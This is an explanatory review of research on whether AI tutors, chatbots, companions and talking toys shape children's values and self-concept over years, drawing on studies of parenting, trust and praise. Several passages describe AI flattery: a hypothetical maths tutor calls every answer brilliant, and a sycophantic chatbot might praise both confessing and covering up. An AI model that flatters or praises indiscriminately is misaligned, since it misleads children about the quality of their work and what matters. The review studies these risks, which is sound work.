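# Measuring the values that AI caregivers and tutors pass on to children over years

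## What is being measured and why it is hard

Children learn what matters in life partly from the people who raise and teach them, often without any explicit lesson. If a parent lights up at a school prize but barely notices a kindness, the child may conclude that achievement matters more. Since ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, many children have also begun talking with AI systems that explain homework, play with them, comfort them and praise them. Researchers want to know whether these systems pass on values too. Most of the methods for studying this come from older research on parenting and on the effects of television and other media.

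Suppose a girl starts using an AI maths tutor at seven. The tutor calls every answer brilliant, including the wrong ones, which it then corrects. At twenty answers a session, four sessions a week and forty weeks a year, it will have called her answers brilliant 9,600 times by the time she is ten. At that age she gives up quickly on hard problems and hides work she is unsure of, and her parents blame the tutor.

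They may be right, but plenty of ten-year-olds who never had an AI tutor behave the same way. Her parents and teacher also praise her, and her parents may have bought the tutor because she was already uneasy about maths. Evidence that the tutor changed her would have to include a measurement from before she started using it, a record of what it said, and some idea of how she would have turned out without it. Researchers can only estimate that last part from groups of similar children, so a careful answer will nearly always be about children like her and won't establish whether the tutor changed her in particular.

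### Values, self-concept and implicit transmission

A value is a lasting view of what matters in life, such as honesty, achievement or obedience. It guides choices across situations, and this is the part of the definition that matters most for measurement. If the girl hides doubtful work only from the tutor, she has learned something about the tutor, but if she also hides mistakes from her football coach and her friends, a value may have shifted. Self-concept is what a child believes about their own abilities, character and worth. It can change separately from values. For example, a girl can come to think she is brilliant at maths while caring no more about achievement than before. Praise can affect both, and not always in the direction the adult intends.

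Implicit transmission means passing on values through habits, reactions and standards, without stated lessons. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged five and six, who named an AI-enabled stuffed toy Gremmy and put it to bed beside their other animals. When the battery ran low, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, and the child began searching the house. The toy did not suggest asking a grown-up. The manufacturer probably did not mean this as a lesson about when to turn to an adult, and one such moment is unlikely to teach a child much, but several hundred might.

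Researchers have studied two related problems far more. One is harmful content. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, ran 180 test conversations on ten AI systems and examined 1,800 replies on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. About one in thirty replies from mainstream chatbots received a high-risk rating, according to *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026), by the Irish online-safety group Children of the Digital Age. A rater can judge this kind of content one reply at a time. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, describes a toy that, when asked why China's president looks like Winnie the Pooh, scolds the child for an "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful" remark. Here too, a rater can see the standard being enforced from a single transcript. But a rater who checked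 the maths tutor's 9,600 cheerful replies one at a time would pass them all, because any influence they have comes from repetition.

The other related area of research is persuasion on a single issue, where researchers have an AI push people towards a particular view or action and then check whether they moved towards it. *Children of the Digital Age* also summarises two such experiments, in which 14,779 UK adults talked with an AI for about seven minutes and researchers then recorded whether they signed real petitions or how they divided charitable donations. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults, aged about 23 on average, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant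 then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their rating and four with a neutral one. Ratings moved in the intended direction and had not moved back two weeks later, although participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people are asked a second time. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation. Even so, the experiment does little to show how to measure the maths tutor's influence. The researchers knew which judgments to measure because they had chosen which ones to try to change. A tutor that praises everything isn't aimed at a particular judgment, so a researcher must first guess whether to look for a change in honesty, persistence, desire for approval or something nobody has thought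 of. Two weeks is also much shorter than the years over which a tutor could influence a child.

### Which products count, and how many children use them

Four kinds of product matter here: AI tutors, general chatbots such as ChatGPT, companions such as Character.AI that companies market as friends or partners, and talking toys. A child can return to any of them day after day, and they respond to what that particular child says or does. They partly fill the role of a caregiver when they comfort, instruct, correct and praise, though none of them feeds a child or is responsible for the child's safety. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of children using chatbots built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT. It found children treating the chatbots as parental figures, teachers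 and close friends.

How a chatbot is marketed is a poor guide to the role it plays for a child. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 for eSafety, the country's online-safety regulator. It found that 78% had used an AI assistant, meaning a chatbot that its maker sells as a practical tool, and 8% had used an AI companion. But half of those who had used an assistant had gone to it for something personal or social, such as health advice or a chat about their feelings.

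Ofcom, the UK regulator, published its survey on 24 November 2026 under the headline *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Reports of the survey give different age ranges for the exact figure, 81%. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies it to ages 11 to 17, though it gives 8 to 17 for another result from the survey. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that Ofcom questioned 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, and that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. The wider age range is almost certainly correct. The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots* (2026) also reports a figure of 81%, but from a separate Vodafone poll of children aged 11 to 16.

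These headline figures are a poor guide to influence over years, because a child who tried a chatbot once counts the same as one who talks to it every evening. Daily use is much rarer. In Australia, 16% of all the children surveyed used an assistant or companion at least once a day. In the UK, 35% of child users did, or about 28% of all children online. Among the UK users, 53% had used a chatbot for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to.

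None of these surveys would have included the seven-year-old with the maths tutor. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a nationally representative US survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Use was already common among the youngest respondents, with 36% of nine-year-olds having used a chatbot or companion. For children under nine, the best available number is an estimate of toy sales. Spichak puts worldwide sales of AI toys in 2025 at 22 million, 10 million of them educational, but gives no source, and a toy that is sold may go mostly unused. There is little research on the toys. Spichak reports that a University of Cambridge team found only seven earlier studies, all from before the spread of large language models, and then observed 14 children playing with a toy called Gabbo.

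### Four links from the AI's words to a lasting change

A claim that an AI has changed a child's values rests on four links, and this reference follows them in order.

Output is what the AI says. For the maths tutor, that means how often it praises, in what words, and whether the praise depends on the quality of the work. Developers can measure this today because they hold the logs and can run test conversations.

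Exposure is how much of that talk, and of which kind, a particular child has received. The girl may miss some of it by muting the sound or skipping to the next sum. Asking parents is not enough, because in the Australian survey only 43% of the parents whose child had used a companion knew about it. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* drew on the keystrokes that young people typed into AI apps, which are a better record than memory but don't include the AI's replies, where the praise appears.

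Change in the child means that the girl's values or self-concept at ten differ from what they were at seven, on a measure that works at both ages. This is hard to measure because a seven-year-old and a ten-year-old may understand the same question differently.

Researchers must also show that the AI caused the change and that the change lasts after the child stops using the product or switches to another. All children change as they grow up, so a before-and-after difference is weak evidence of the AI's effect without similar children for comparison.

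The claim that an AI passed a value on to a child fails if any link between the AI's behavior and the child's values is missing. A tutor can heavily praise children who ignore it, and a child can hear years of praise without being changed by it. The child can also influence the AI. A chatbot adapts to its user, so a child who already craves approval may draw more praise from it than other children do, and a researcher could then mistake the craving for a result of the praise.

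### Effect size, correlation and confounding

Suppose a researcher gives 200 ten-year-olds, half of whom use an AI tutor, a questionnaire that scores their confidence with hard maths from 0 to 100. The tutor users average 47 and the others 53. To judge whether six points is a lot, the researcher compares it with the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary and is 12 in this example. The effect size, written *d*, is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation: (47 − 53) / 12 = −0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average tutor user is less confident than about 69% of the non-users.

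Tutor use and low confidence are therefore correlated. Suppose the researcher also knows which children were anxious about maths before any of them had a tutor.

| | Tutor users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious beforehand | 80 children, average 45 | 20 children, average 45 |
| Not anxious beforehand | 20 children, average 55 | 80 children, average 55 |
| All | 100 children, average 47 | 100 children, average 53 |

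Tutor users and non-users score the same among anxious children, and also among the rest. The whole gap between users and non-users arises because parents of anxious children bought more tutors. This is called confounding. A third factor, here earlier anxiety, affects both who uses the product and how they score, which creates a correlation that the product did not cause. Confounding can also hide a real effect, for instance if the parents who buy tutors also spend more time helping their children. The researcher could split the table this way only because someone had measured anxiety in advance.

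In the Australian survey, for example, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used an AI companion, against 7% of children without any disability or diagnosis. Researchers who found lower self-worth among companion users would have to account for that difference before blaming the companions. A one-off survey cannot show whether the condition or the companion came first, so researchers turn to experiments and to studies that measure the same children repeatedly.

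Effect sizes from different studies are also hard to compare. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, when the chatbot argued for a lower rating of a scenario, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and 6.81 two weeks later. The paper reports effect sizes of 0.83 to 1.05. Dividing the falls in rating by the spread between participants, as in the maths example, gives about 0.6 and 0.7. The reported figures are probably higher because they use a different divisor, which is common when a study measures the same people twice. The effect is sizeable either way, but the figure of 1.05 is not directly comparable with an effect size from a study that compares two groups of children.

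### No study has yet followed children's values through years of AI use

A search in early December 2026 found no published study that has followed children's values through years of AI use. The closest, *From "usefulness" to "dependence"* (Zhang, 2026), surveyed 524 Chinese university students four times over 18 months. It measured trust in AI, dependence on it, and moral disengagement, which is the ways people excuse conduct they would otherwise condemn. But it did not study children, and moral disengagement is only a small part of what a person values.

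Research on younger people is mostly short-term. Jayathilake and Ma found that most of their 35 studies involved one session or a few brief ones, and they caution that the results reflect children's immediate responses and cannot be taken as evidence of how they develop. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, a study of adolescents who use Snapchat's My AI chatbot, measured them at one point in time and calls for longer studies of identity and self-esteem. A 2026 review, *Conversational AI and Personal Growth*, reports that almost no studies are long enough to detect changes in identity.

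Long-term evidence is lacking partly because the products are so new. Even a study that enrolled seven-year-olds the week ChatGPT appeared would have followed them only to age eleven. Companies also replace the underlying models every few months, so a child who spends three years with "the same" tutor may have used half a dozen models, each with a different way of giving praise. The lack of long-term evidence therefore counts neither for nor against an influence, but it means that expectations about AI have to start from research on parents, teachers and friends, which goes back much further.

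## How a child takes on values from those around them

In psychology, socialisation is the process by which a child comes to share a group's standards, beliefs and values. Grusec and Davidov, in *Socializing Children*, include implicit transmission in this process. They also stress that children build values from their experience rather than adopting them ready-made. For example, one daughter of a strict father can become strict herself while her sister resolves never to be.

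Four accounts of how children take on values are useful for thinking about AI. They cover different parts of the process and are mostly compatible, but each leads to different expectations about what a chatbot could pass on.

### Learning from a model

Bandura (1971) argued in *Social Learning Theory* that people learn most of what they do from the example of others, whether or not that example is intended. The learner has to notice what someone does, remember it, be able to reproduce it and have some reason to. A boy who watches his mother check a bill line by line may not check his own sums until months later, when a mistake would first have consequences for him.

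An AI sets an example too. The maths tutor produces each solution at once, without a false start, so a girl who uses it for three years sees plenty of fluent work and no struggle. She also sees how it handles its own errors. On Bandura's account, she should copy such habits, especially if they seem to work, and keep them up when the tutor is switched off. A study could test this by giving one group of children a tutor that points out its own slips and another group a tutor that corrects them silently. It would count against the account if the first group noticed the habit, remembered it and had good reason to use it, yet admitted mistakes to their teachers no more often than the second.

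Bandura gave rewards a smaller role than earlier learning theorists had. A reward can strengthen a habit directly, but mostly people learn from it which actions work and gain a reason to repeat them. In experiments he describes, an experimenter rewarded certain kinds of words as people talked freely. Researchers disagreed about whether the rewards had any effect on people who hadn't noticed the pattern. Postman and Sassenrath found that people improved slightly before they noticed it and sharply afterwards. People who had noticed it but didn't care for the reward didn't change their behavior, or even did the opposite.

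A child might therefore absorb a standard from praise without being aware of it, but slowly. Bandura (1989), in *Social cognitive theory*, remarks in passing that "parents usually do not praise their children unless they do something praiseworthy", to make the point that children's own behaviour brings out some parts of their surroundings and not others. The girl's tutor, however, praises every answer, so there is no pattern for her to find, and the praise should teach her little about which maths is good. It may still affect how she sees herself, which is the subject of the experiments on praise.

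### Perceiving the message and accepting it

A father tells off his son for lying about a broken cup. The father means that lying is wrong, but the boy may conclude that broken cups make his father angry, and hide the next one he breaks. Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of parental discipline methods on the child's internalization of values*, divide the way a child takes on a parent's values into two steps. The child first has to perceive the parent's message accurately, and then accepts or rejects it. The boy is more likely to accept it if the rebuke seems fair, if he wants to agree with his father, and if he feels he reached the conclusion himself.

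The first step is hard to apply to an AI, because there may be no intended message for the child to perceive. A researcher has to treat the pattern in the tutor's replies as the message and then find out how the child interprets it, perhaps by asking her what the tutor likes best. Two children with identical logs might give different answers, such as "getting it right" and "being quick", and on this account they should take on different values. A child who dismisses the praise as just how the tutor talks should not take on either value.

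The account would be wrong if children moved just as far towards the tutor's pattern when they had misread or dismissed it. Postman and Sassenrath saw small gains before people noticed anything, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously, although choosing words in a laboratory is very different from valuing honesty.

### Making the value one's own

A child can follow a standard for years without holding it. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, treats internalisation (coming to hold a standard as one's own) as a matter of degree. Grusec and Davidov set out its stages, which the girl checking her sums can illustrate. At first her reason is external: she checks because the tutor awards stars for it. Later she checks because she would feel ashamed of a careless slip. This reason is called introjected, meaning that she now puts the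 pressure on herself. If she comes to check because she cares about getting things right, the reason is identified. It is integrated once checking fits with her wider sense of what matters, so that she is equally careful about repeating gossip.

According to the theory, adults move a child along this line by supporting her autonomy. They give reasons for their demands, offer choices within limits, acknowledge her feelings, and describe her work more than they judge it. A related idea in the same book is that pressure works best when it is only just enough, because a child who behaves well under heavy pressure attributes her behavior to the pressure.

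A chatbot could meet these criteria fairly well. It can explain its reasons as often as a child asks, and it has almost no power to punish. Its weak authority may even help, since a child who follows its suggestion can hardly conclude that it forced her to. But stars and constant praise are judgments, and behaviour that depends on them should fade when they stop. The theory would be wrong about AI if habits encouraged with stars lasted as long after the tutoring ended as habits encouraged with reasons.

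### Deciding whom to believe

Children cannot check most of what they hear, so they have to choose whom to trust, and research on selective trust studies how they choose. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes a typical experiment. It begins with a history phase in which one informant names things reliably and the other doesn't. The researchers then record which informant the child asks about something new and whose answer the child endorses. Children favoured the reliable informant. When a robot and a human had both been reliable, they tended to pick the robot.

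*Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) found that three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human, while five-year-olds sided with whichever informant was accurate.

If children trust those who have been accurate, a child who catches the tutor calling a wrong answer brilliant should discount its next compliment. If the child caught it repeatedly and still believed the compliments, that would be evidence against this account. Values are a harder case because a child can find out whether the tutor named an animal correctly, but can't check a claim that winning matters more than fairness in the same way. Children who trust a tutor on facts might also trust it on values, or they might keep the two apart. They do distinguish between factual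 and social questions. In *The Minds That Matter*, children chose between two robots with different mental capacities, labelled Mind and Heart, and the odds of their picking Mind were about two and a half times as high for factual questions as for social ones.

### Attention, trust and adoption

These accounts distinguish attention, trust and adoption, which reports about children and AI often conflate. A child pays attention to an AI when she turns to it and notices what it does, and she trusts it when she accepts what it tells her. She adopts a value when it guides her choices in other situations, when the AI is absent. Adoption is the outcome that matters here, but existing studies provide the least evidence about it.

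Children often choose to learn from devices rather than people, but this does not necessarily mean they trust the devices more. Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026), in *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, report that about 74% of fourth- and fifth-graders chose digital platforms over people as a source for learning. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, more children chose to put a science question to a voice assistant than to a teacher. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, offered thirty children aged five and six a choice between an Amazon Echo speaker and a human. The children preferred to learn from the speaker but did not trust it more than the human.

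In the toughest comparison, Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden set ChatGPT against the child's own mother or father. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the experiment, published in September 2026, in detail. Thirty-five six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds each heard 21 questions and chose who should answer each one. The parent was on the phone in a nearby room, and ChatGPT spoke from an iPad. Only the chosen one replied, and neither could hear when the child chose the other. Seven questions were about facts, seven about the child's own life, and seven about how to interpret other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing.

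The researchers scored each set of questions from −7, for a child who always chose the parent, to +7, for one who always chose the AI. The percentages below are the average scores converted into the share of questions on which children chose the AI.

| Kind of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2.23 (66%) | 2.09 (65%) |
| Other people | 2.74 (70%) | 2.83 (70%) |
| The child's own life | −2.60 (31%) | −4.26 (20%) |

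The middle row is surprising. The researchers had made no prediction about it, and the children treated other people's behaviour much like the distance to the moon, as something to look up. Yet 82% of the children said that the machine could make mistakes. Among the eight-year-olds the figure was 94%, but only one of those 35 thought that the parent knew more. A child can reasonably think that a source makes mistakes and still knows more than a parent, so what Astor and colleagues call a developmental paradox may be less of one than it sounds.

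The experiment shows that the children paid attention to the AI and had some trust in its knowledge, but not that they adopted what it told them. It measured only whom they asked, and a child could ask ChatGPT about a staring classmate and ignore the reply. How to interpret a stare is also not a question of values, although the answer may suggest whether to assume the best or the worst of people. The children had just spent about five minutes chatting with the AI, which had their names and interests, and novelty may have been part of its appeal. All of them came from one Swedish university city, and nobody asked them why they chose as they did.

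The psychologists Girouard and Gelman reach a similar conclusion about facts from their own studies in *Children's Trust in Technology* (Joan Ganz Cooney Center, 2026). By age seven, children often prefer devices to people for science, current events and even predictions about the future. Their work on privacy suggests that suspicion of technology comes late. Until about 11, children judged the electronic tracking of someone else's belongings almost entirely by how useful it was for finding lost things. They also often held the user, rather than the system, responsible for what happened to information stored online. A child who thinks this way about an AI tutor might also blame herself when its encouragement turns out to be hollow, but nobody seems to have tested that.

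An AI's manner also affects how much older children trust it. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In the relational version, the chatbot speaks like a friend, saying "I care" and "I've got your back". In the transparent version, it is kind but mentions that AI has no feelings, and it talks about what many students experience. In both versions, the chatbot encourages the student to speak to the group.

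The adolescents preferred the relational style more often than the transparent one, and parents were more inclined towards the transparent style than their children were. On five-point scales, the adolescents rated the relational chatbot higher for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83, an effect size of about 0.6) and for trust (3.95 against 3.64, about 0.3). The paper describes the two styles as similarly helpful. That is hard to reconcile with its average helpfulness ratings of 4.29 and 3.88, which differ by more than the trust ratings do.

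The adolescents rated a chatbot they had read about but not talked to. The relational script also contains more praise ("super brave", "I'm proud"), so friendliness may not account for the whole difference. Still, both versions gave nearly the same advice, and a change of manner was enough to raise trust, which should make acceptance more likely on Grusec and Goodnow's account. None of the ratings concerned what the adolescents themselves valued, so it is still a guess whether those who accept a value would go on to adopt it.

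It is hard to tell whether very young children trust an AI toy. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* summarises observations of children playing with one called Gabbo. Children hugged and kissed the toy and told it that they loved it, but Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautions that this might be no more than vivid imagination. The toy responded poorly to pretend play and to sadness. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. When another three-year-old said "I'm sad", it answered that it was "a happy little bot" and proposed to keep the fun going.

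The researchers note that the second reply may have signalled that the child's sadness was unimportant. If so, the lesson came from the toy mishearing the child. The observations show attention and affection, and they show how an AI can send a message that nobody wrote. They don't show whether the child received it. A few weeks of such replies might teach a three-year-old to keep sadness to herself, or only that Gabbo doesn't help when she is sad.

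Children can also become hostile to these toys. University of Washington's *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes eight children who began with polite questions but, after communication broke down several times, called the toys ugly and evil and joked about throwing them in the ocean. The children paid plenty of attention to the toys but showed little sign of trusting them.

In a review of 35 studies, Jayathilake and Ma examined anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings and intentions to something that isn't human. They found that four features encouraged it: a human-like persona, help that adjusts to the child, supportive companionship, and embodiment in a non-human character. Toy makers therefore can't prevent anthropomorphism by giving an AI the body of a fantasy creature.

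Children in these studies often knew that the chatbot was a machine but still responded to it socially. They also explained its breakdowns in human terms. Similarly, a six-year-old in Uppsala, asked whether the AI could make mistakes, said "he just lied". Anthropomorphism could plausibly lead to trust, because a child who sees a chatbot as a person may care what it thinks of her. But she can also find that person silly, so anthropomorphism does not show that she trusts the chatbot, still less that she has adopted its values.

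### How an AI differs from a parent

All four accounts come from research on people, and an AI differs from a parent in ways that could strengthen or weaken its influence.

The most obvious difference between an AI tutor and a parent is patience. The tutor answers a fortieth question as cheerfully as the first, which removes the pressure that self-determination theory regards as harmful. A parent who snaps teaches fractions less well, but the child learns that other people have limits and perhaps sees an adult apologise. An AI that never tires doesn't provide that example. The World Economic Forum's *Our children risk learning to be human from a machine* (2026) raises the possibility that AI companions built for toddlers and preschoolers could affect how these children develop persistence and learn to sustain relationships. The experiments so far don't test this.

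An AI is also more consistent than a parent, at least in manner. Mothers and fathers disagree with each other, and both are stricter on some days than on others. A child should perceive a message more easily when it arrives in the same form thousands of times. But the AI may be much less consistent in what it approves of. A chatbot prone to sycophancy can praise a girl's plan to confess to something one day and her plan to cover it up the next. She may then learn to look only for approval, since nothing else in the responses stays the same.

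*Rethinking Young Children's Social Information Processing* describes conversational AI as a social partner that replies without lived experience, personal stakes or a place in a culture. A parent has to live with the child, as Grusec and Davidov point out, and so has good reason to care whether the child lies. Having a stake matters for a method of discipline they discuss, in which the adult points out how the child's behaviour has hurt someone, and which studies link to a stronger conscience. A chatbot can explain that a lie hurt a friend, but if it claims to be hurt itself, it is either pretending or mistaken. It also can't look hurt. Axios' *Chatbots' new job* (2025) quotes a researcher on the facial expressions and body language that children miss in front of a screen, and much of what a parent values shows in the face before the parent speaks. On the other hand, a child might trust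 an adviser more because it has nothing to gain. The Uppsala children may have reasoned this way, but they weren't asked.

An AI also adapts to a child differently from the way a parent does. Shah and Murphy-Reuter point out that children have long had one-sided bonds with television characters who seem to speak to them, and that conversational AI adds live responses to what the child has just said. Parents also respond live, but they draw on years of knowing the child. One child in Uppsala said that the AI knows more about everything, "but my mom knows more about me". An AI knows a child mainly through what the child types, so the same tutor could encourage a competitive boy and a timid girl differently, making him more competitive and her more timid.

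A parent's habits reach a few children, while a popular AI tutor's reach millions. Children who use the same AI should grow more alike over the years if the habits it shows every child matter more, and less alike if its adaptation to each child matters more. In the first case, a researcher who compared these children only with one another would miss the effect, because they would all have shifted together.

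Small effects are also worth finding when a tutor teaches many children. Suppose a tutor lowered children's willingness to admit mistakes by a tenth of a standard deviation, which no parent would notice. If that willingness follows a bell curve, the share of children more than two standard deviations below the old average would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%, or about 6,000 more children in every million.

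### Will parents and friends outweigh it?

Grusec and Davidov give several reasons for putting parents ahead of every other influence on a child. A child bonds with parents first, and society gives parents formal responsibility for the child's care. Parents can also watch what the child does from day to day and respond to it. A child can usually leave a teacher or a friend, but not a parent. It is easier still for a child to stop using a chatbot.

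Judith Rich Harris argued in 1995 that groups outside the family do more to socialise children than parents do, and decades earlier Jean Piaget had given friends the larger part in moral development. He thought a child can't really argue with a parent, so she learns to take another point of view seriously among equals. This gives little support to the idea that an AI could play the same role as friends. A chatbot that gives way whenever a child pushes back is not an equal in Piaget's sense, because it has no point of view she needs to take seriously.

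The case is convincing about the relative size of these influences on the average child. A ten-year-old's honesty probably owes more to her mother than to her AI maths tutor. But the tutor could still have a small influence that matters across millions of children. Parents and friends can only outweigh an AI on subjects that the child raises with them, and the Australian survey found that many children take personal matters to an assistant. Friends may also spread the AI's influence. If a class picks up a tutor's way of talking about mistakes, a child who has never used the tutor will hear it from them in the playground. If Harris is right about peer groups, this could affect children more than anything the tutor tells them directly.

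A study that reports only the average for all children may also miss those an AI influences most. Kim and colleagues found that adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot reported worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent one or liked both. This is a correlation from a single survey, and liking a chatbot's transcript is very different from taking on its values. But it suggests that the children most drawn to a friendly AI often have the weakest relationships to counter its influence. If so, that influence should be largest among children with weak ties at home.

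## Praise, standards and the child's view of themselves

Praise has been studied more than any other everyday habit through which an adult might change how a child sees herself. Person praise credits a fixed quality of the child ("you're so smart"), while process praise credits effort, a strategy or an action ("you tried a new way"). Both can be inflated, meaning stronger than the work deserves. The maths tutor that calls every answer brilliant inflates its praise, but it praises the answer rather than the girl, so the well-known experiments on telling children they are clever apply to it only partly.

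### Praise for intelligence and praise for effort

*Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) reported six experiments with American fifth-graders, most of them about ten years old. In the first, each of 128 children worked individually on ten pattern puzzles for four minutes. The experimenter told every child, "Wow, you did very well on these problems," and announced a score of at least 80%, although on average the children had solved only about two-thirds of the puzzles they tried. She then told children in one group, "You must be smart at these problems," and those in another, "You must have worked hard at these problems." She gave a third group no further feedback.

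Each child then chose between two kinds of problems to do later, ones that would make them look good and ones they would learn a lot from. Next, they all tried a much harder set, and the experimenter told them they had done a lot worse. Afterward, the children rated the puzzles, explained their poor result, and worked on a third set that was as easy as the first.

| | "You must be smart" | Nothing more | "You must have worked hard" |
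|---|---|---|---|
| Chose problems that would make them look good | 67% | about half | 8% |
| Wanted to take the puzzles home (1 to 6) | 3.25 | 4.30 | 4.53 |
| Enjoyed the puzzles (1 to 6) | 4.11 | 4.52 | 4.89 |
| Change in score from first set to third | −0.92 | +0.13 | +1.21 |

The outer columns of the last row differ by 2.13 puzzles, an effect size of about 1.3. That is surprisingly large for one sentence from a stranger, which is reason to suspect that chance or something about the set-up enlarged it.

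Children in the middle column, who heard only that they did very well, wanted to take the puzzles home almost as much as the effort group did. The remark about being smart therefore seems to have put children off more than the remark about hard work encouraged them. In the scores, the two remarks had effects of about equal size in opposite directions. Because even the middle group heard praise, the experiment did not test the absence of praise.

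Mueller and Dweck argue that praise for intelligence teaches a child to treat her results as a measure of her ability, so she takes a low score to mean that she isn't clever. The children's own explanations fit this. When they divided the blame for their failure into 36 parts, the children praised for intelligence gave about 16 to lack of ability and 5 to lack of effort, while those praised for effort gave 10 to ability and 12 to effort.

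Two of the later experiments tested other explanations. One measured 51 children right after they succeeded and found no difference between the groups in enjoyment, persistence or what they expected to score next, so the groups differed only after the children had failed. In the other, a second experimenter, who did not know which praise each child had heard, told the children they had done badly. The children praised for intelligence still reacted worst, which suggests that they were judging themselves and not just worrying about disappointing the person who had called them smart.

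The result most relevant to values concerns honesty. In the third experiment, 88 children described the puzzles for an unknown child in another state and reported how many they had solved, with reason to believe that no adult would see what they wrote. In the intelligence group, 11 children (38%) overstated their score, compared with 4 (13%) in the effort group and 4 (14%) of the rest. If the finding is real, a remark about ability made some children less honest, although nobody had mentioned honesty. However, the experiment recorded only one lie on one afternoon, and it does not show whether those children would also have lied in other situations, such as after breaking a cup.

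### Have the results held up?

The evidence was already mixed in 1998. Mueller and Dweck acknowledge that Schunk had sometimes found ability praise better than effort praise for children's confidence, and that Miller and colleagues had improved children's maths by telling them they had excellent ability. They reply that this earlier work mostly looked at children who were succeeding, whereas the harm from ability praise appears after failure.

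Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. *Effects of Praise and “Easy” Feedback on Children’s Persistence and Self-Evaluations* (Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues) lists several that found the same advantage for process praise, mainly among children of about four to six. In many of these studies, children imagined succeeding and failing. When Henderlong Corpus and Lepper gave children real puzzles, praise of any type made the younger ones more persistent, and only older girls did better with process praise. Li and Bates (2019) tested 9- to 13-year-olds in China and could not reproduce the advantage.

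Defenders of the original finding have suggested that culture may affect how children respond to praise. That might explain the result in China, but Bennett-Pierre and colleagues also found no clear difference among 150 American children aged seven and eight. The children solved two easy shape puzzles over a video call. After each one they heard person praise, process praise or one of two remarks about how easy it must have been, or were told only that they had finished. They then ran out of time on a hard puzzle. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they could not pick out a favourable comparison afterwards.

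Children persisted slightly more after process praise than after person praise (*d* = 0.22) and rated themselves slightly higher after person praise (*d* = 0.25), but chance could easily have produced either difference. With only 30 children in each group, the persistence result is compatible with anything from a modest advantage for person praise (about 0.3) to a fairly large one for process praise (about 0.7). In Mueller and Dweck's first experiment, the difference in wanting to carry on with the puzzles was about 1.0. The newer study therefore makes an effect that large unlikely in children of this age, but a smaller effect that would still matter remains possible.

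Bennett-Pierre and colleagues note that their design may have hidden an effect. The children failed only once, and the experimenter told them only that they hadn't finished, not that they had done badly. Answers to the six questions in the persistence score were also weakly correlated, which tends to shrink any difference between groups. These are reasonable defences of the 1998 finding, but they also narrow it. If praise for intelligence does harm only after a blunt failure on something like a test, it may do little harm in an app that never tells a child she has failed. The harm might then appear in a school exam, where the app's developer wouldn't see it.

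Process praise can also carry risks. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues cite research in which adolescents took praise for effort as a sign that the adult thought they had little ability. A fifteen-year-old told "you must have worked hard" after doing an easy sum has some reason to draw that conclusion.

### Praise at home over several years

Parents praise a child for years, whereas an experimenter does so in a single sentence. Elizabeth Gunderson and colleagues recorded families at home when the children were between 14 and 38 months old, and tested the children about five years later. They reported in 2013 that children who had heard a higher proportion of process praise were more likely to believe that intelligence can grow, and were keener on challenges. Child & Family Blog's *Praise for toddlers predicts cognitive development in the long term* gives "You did a great job trying to put that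 back!" as an example of process praise at that age, and "good girl!" as an example of praise for the child as a person.

Person praise did not predict the children's later beliefs, which does not fit well with Mueller and Dweck's explanation that person praise is the harmful kind. Perhaps a two-year-old learns nothing about ability from "good girl", and the harm begins when children are old enough to compare themselves with others. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues describe a study in which mothers reported over ten days how they praised their 8- to 12-year-olds. Six months later, the children who had heard more person praise were more inclined to think of intelligence as fixed.

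Evidence on older children can also mix praise with criticism. University of Georgia's *You’re so smart!* (2022) describes a study that linked parents' "person responses" to lower motivation and achievement in maths. But person responses include "Math just isn't your thing" as well as "You're so smart", and the critical ones could well account for most of the link.

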